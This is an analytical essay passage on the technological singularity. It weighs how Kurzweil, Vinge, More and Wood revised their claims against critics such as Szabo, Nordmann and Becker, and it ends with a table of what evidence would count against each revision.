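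Kurzweil used the early internet to explain how a smooth curve can still bring dramatic change. When the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million computers to 80 million and changed ordinary life. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but they differ in what people can do with a network of each size. The argument for a singularity therefore has to rest on what machines will be able to do, not on the shape of the curve.

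Kurzweil had described the horizon differently in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), where he wrote that a wall across the future implies infinite change and compared it to an event horizon where density is infinite. Both the physics and the metaphor are better in his later version. He could drop the infinity without changing his forecasts, since they all used finite quantities.

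Kurzweil also rejected a use of one of his own charts. It plots the gaps between major steps in evolution and technology against how long ago they happened, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line towards the present, and Kelly cited the result. The line on such a chart implies ever shorter gaps as it approaches whatever date the author calls "now", so an author in 1900 could have drawn much the same picture. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart shows only that change has accelerated. If so, it can't help date a singularity, and his dates depend on other trends, such as the price of computing.

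David Wood of London Futurists avoids the contradiction differently. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* borrows the idea of "singular points" from the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. One example is a rock balanced on a mountain ridge. The slightest push decides which valley it falls into, so nobody can predict where it will land, but anyone on the ridge can describe both valleys. In the same way, someone can describe a good and a terrible outcome of superintelligence without knowing which will happen. This seems to be the best repair of the unpredictability claim, because it explains why prediction fails and also gives people a reason to act before the outcome is decided. However, it makes the singularity less special, since close elections are unpredictable for the same reason.

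### Faith presented as science

The computer scientist Nick Szabo called the singularity incoherent and basically religious in a 2011 blog post. He accepted that computers help to design better computers, and that growth may be faster than exponential for a while. But he argued that all explosive growth must flatten out, because nothing travels faster than light and so the matter a civilisation can reach and compute with grows at most with the cube of time. He also thought that specialised machines would beat a general intelligence in the market, and that if unpredictability makes something a singularity, the stock market has always been one.

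The physical limit on computation is real but very far away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, more than 10^35 times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Engineers will surely stop well short of that, but we can't infer from the limit whether machines will overtake people. Szabo's argument also shows at most that endless growth is impossible, not that the idea of a singularity is incoherent. His point about the stock market does succeed against anyone who defines the singularity by unpredictability alone.

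Max More worried about the singularity's resemblance to religion long before Szabo made the same criticism. In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More warned that descriptions like Vinge's came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture", the sudden rescue of the faithful that some Christians expect. He was already meeting "Passive Singularitarians", his name for people who hoped to live for centuries but didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

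Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity. But he also suggested that people may long for salvation because the singularity is coming, which would mean that religion has hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. He gave no evidence for this, and followers of any prophecy could make the same claim.

Vinge dealt with the charge better. He suspected that he had taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he thought that thinkers who deny such biases deceive themselves. When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge felt strongly drawn to agree, but noted that many successful ideologies have made the same two claims, sometimes correctly.

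Vinge also named signs that would count for or against a singularity. He would bet against one if large software projects kept collapsing and engineers found no new way to build them. For that case, he proposed a rule that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold gain in hardware improves software by the same fixed amount. He thought a singularity was likely if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biological methods. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would be another sign that one was coming. Neural networks fit his description of biological methods fairly well, while mass unemployment hasn't appeared. Whatever Vinge's motives were, his forecast is not simply an article of faith, because the signs he named can fail to appear.

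### Has technology accelerated?

Kurzweil's version of the thesis assumes that technological progress has been speeding up, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He compared his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers spread, the contraceptive pill change society, and the moon landings lead to little. Enthusiasts point to the steep rise in productivity since about 1750, which he attributed to capitalism.

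Such lists depend on what one counts. Nordmann's readers replied with lists that included medical scanners, satellite navigation and the internet. Productivity figures are less arbitrary, and they support Nordmann. A reader of one of More's essays pointed out in 2025 that American productivity rose by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Annual growth thus slowed from about 2.1% to 1.7%. Someone replied, agreeing that recent decades provide little evidence of a smooth exponential, but adding that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend.

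Kurzweil generally answers critics that each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next, and that even world wars and the Great Depression barely disturbed the trend. He could add that exponential growth looks quiet in its early decades, as it did with the Arpanet. That may be true, but one could say the same of any number of quiet decades. The argument needs a measure, chosen in advance, that should already be rising faster.

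Nordmann's argument damages Kurzweil's version much more than Good's. As one of his readers wrote, past acceleration supports the idea of a singularity but isn't necessary for it, because the idea depends on whether AI can improve itself. A machine could start doing that even after a century of slow progress.

Nordmann also attacked extending a trend from one field into another. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts expected the rate to match speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the real limit was the great concentration needed to send each bit. The forecast missed its date, but Nordmann was also too pessimistic. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that electrodes implanted in the brain of a woman with motor neurone disease had let her produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak. Ordinary conversation runs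 at about 160 words a minute.

His most original point is that experts, who are usually sceptical of bold claims in their own field, have to take one another's claims on trust in projects that combine several fields. Yudkowsky gave a near-perfect example in the 1998 discussion when he relied on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's assurance that extremely fast computers were possible, and said that he would assure Drexler in turn that someone could program them. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power and a Manhattan Project he could build a superhuman scientific intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. To his credit, he now calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

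### Becker's attack and Wood's reply

In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker attacks the singularity along with space colonies and other ambitions of technology billionaires. Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, agrees that these billionaires overrate themselves outside their own fields, are naive about settling other planets, and disregard their critics. But he accuses Becker of arguing against weak versions of the case for superintelligence. Wood is a hostile reader, so his summaries may make Becker's arguments seem weaker than they are.

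According to Wood, Becker assumes that superintelligence would require a complete understanding of the brain and a minutely detailed copy of it. Wood answers that developers now grow AI systems through training, and that these systems develop abilities nobody specified. He is right, at least about performance, but Becker's doubts about scanning brains still matter for uploading.

Becker also objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In reply, Wood imagines a chimpanzee who reassures the others that humans don't exceed them on any single scale, so chimpanzees will always control their own future. The chimpanzee is wrong because one species can dominate another without any agreed measure of intelligence. But the example doesn't show that machines will dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees.

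Becker spends many pages on exponential trends that slowed or stopped, such as Moore's law. Wood replies that the shape of the curve doesn't matter, only whether progress can reach the point where AI improves the design of AI. He asks whether better chips, more data and new architectures are possible, and whether there is any reason to think the human brain is the best possible at predicting and planning. His answers all suggest that further progress is possible, and most of them are plausible. But they don't show that progress can go far enough for AI to improve the design of AI, since each gain may be smaller than the last.

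The remaining points concern danger. Becker apparently suggests that an AI able to examine its own thoughts would be kinder, and Wood answers that intelligent people can be psychopaths. Wood also accuses Becker of treating uncertainty about catastrophe as a reason not to worry, even though both men think that not knowing where the climate's tipping points are makes it more urgent to act. The charge of inconsistency is fair if Wood reports Becker correctly. But the comparison is limited because scientists have measured warming and found abrupt changes in the geological record, while the evidence for a tipping point in AI is much newer and thinner.

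Wood is also right that Bostrom's offensive remarks about race and Musk's poor judgement about Mars don't refute either man's claims about AI, though Musk's record is a reason not to accept his forecasts on his word alone.

Wood blames some of the confusion on his own side. He describes a "Singularity Shadow" of seven faults, which include certainty about dates or outcomes, hype, complacency about risk, hostility to all regulation, and using "singularity" to mean too many things. He says critics see these faults and wrongly dismiss the whole subject. He has a point, but the two men most readers have heard of also show these faults. Kurzweil has kept the same dates for two decades, and Musk keeps announcing that the singularity has arrived. Becker could reasonably direct his criticism at them, but it wouldn't address Wood's position.

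### Fear, hope and evidence

Wood suspects that some critics also have an emotional reason for their views. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* draws on *The Denial of Death*, in which the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people build religions and cultures partly to numb their fear of dying. Critics may similarly dread that machines will destroy humanity or make it unimportant, and so welcome any argument that AI is overhyped or that someone can always pull the plug. Some may also hope that the mind is too special for a machine to match, perhaps because of a religious belief they no longer hold.

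This may be true of some critics, but Wood offers no evidence about how many. It also fits Nordmann poorly, since he complained that talk of the singularity distracts people from problems they already have. The same suggestion can be made about the idea's supporters, since a person who fears death has an obvious reason to believe in uploading, and an executive who sells AI has a financial reason to say that the singularity has begun.

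An argument may still be good even if fear or hope led someone to look for it. If a nervous passenger notices a crack in an aeroplane's wing, an engineer still has to inspect it, even though fear made her look. Wood accepts this, writing that the case for the singularity has to stand up rationally and objectively.

Motives do matter when we have to rely on someone's word. Readers can check Szabo's reasoning about the speed of light without asking why he dislikes the singularity. But when a company redacts the data behind a claim about its own progress, readers can't check the claim, and the company's interests are a good reason for caution.

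### More's non-singular singularity

Transhumanists agree that people should be free to improve themselves, but disagree about almost everything else. Yudkowsky made fun of their disagreement in the 1998 discussion with a mock-biblical account in which "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". In it, the mathematician saw an unknowable future, the economist saw rapid but ordinary growth, and Yudkowsky saw intelligence doing away with the existing rules.

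Another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought that the singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he wrote, so the companies that build such things are superhuman intelligences made of people, contracts and prices. In 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam used a similar idea to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. Thousands of Intel engineers used computers they had helped to create to design better chips, but Intel still didn't get far ahead of everyone else. These examples show that a superhuman organisation can improve its own tools at a manageable pace. They are weaker evidence about machines that could also copy themselves and think much faster than any engineer.

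In their 2002 exchange, More and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anything could stop a singularity. More thought it likely but not inevitable, since biological warfare or a cultural revolt could prevent it. Kurzweil answered that halting technological progress was essentially impossible and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river. More expected a "surge", a historically short passage from human to posthuman life in which people would move at different speeds. His best guess for its date was the middle of this century, and probably no later than 2100.

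In August 2025 More published *The Non-Singular Singularity*, the second essay in a series that began in June with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*. He separates accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a prediction horizon. These match the three schools into which Yudkowsky sorted thinkers, but More treats them as claims that one person can accept or reject separately. Someone could expect technology to keep accelerating while doubting that there will be an intelligence explosion. In 1998 Bostrom held nearly the opposite combination of views, expecting superintelligence to arrive quickly and much of what follows to be predictable.

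The three aren't completely independent. An intelligence explosion would itself be accelerating change, at least in AI, and it would make the future harder to foresee. But neither accelerating change nor an unpredictable future implies an intelligence explosion, so evidence that chips are getting cheaper is not evidence that machines will soon redesign themselves.

More also asks whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding the explosion and the horizon. That question hardly makes sense to anyone who treats the singularity as a single event, because all its parts would then happen together or not at all. If the parts are treated separately, people can want longer lives and better medicine without wanting machines to design their own successors.

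### Clearer, or only safer?

A revision can make a claim clearer or make it harder to refute. Readers can often tell which by asking what would still count against the new version.

| Revision | What it gives up | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998 | Total ignorance of what follows | People follow the effects of superhuman AI as easily as those of earlier inventions |
| More, 2002 | A sudden break | No posthuman life by 2100 |
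| Kurzweil, 2006 | Infinite growth and a single decisive moment | Computing stops getting cheaper long before the 2040s |
| More, 2025 | The idea that the three claims stand or fall together | Different evidence for each claim |
| Wood, 2025 | Smooth exponential curves | AI fails to improve AI, but he sets no deadline |

Kurzweil's revision is a clear improvement because he removed a confusing image and kept forecasts that could prove wrong. More's separation of the three claims also improves the whole debate. It shows that Nordmann can be right about acceleration without having refuted Good, and that enthusiasts can't use a falling price to support a claim about runaway machines.

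Vinge defended his thesis mostly by weakening it. "Less understandable" is much easier to defend than "unknowable", but it comes in degrees, and he never said how much less he meant. More's surge is also a weaker claim than the sudden break Vinge described in 1993. Both retreats were reasonable, since the bolder claim had little support and the weaker one may well be true. The problem is defending the weaker claim and then returning to the bolder one. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many of Vinge's readers, and Vinge kept using it after conceding most of the point.

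Wood's revision is the hardest to judge. Because he drops the exponential curves, his argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's failed predictions, and his central claim, that AI may come to improve AI, is clear enough to investigate. But he also says the danger is urgent, which that claim can't establish without a growth curve or a deadline. He needs separate evidence of how quickly the feedback is developing, so measurements like METR's matter more to his case than Becker's errors do.
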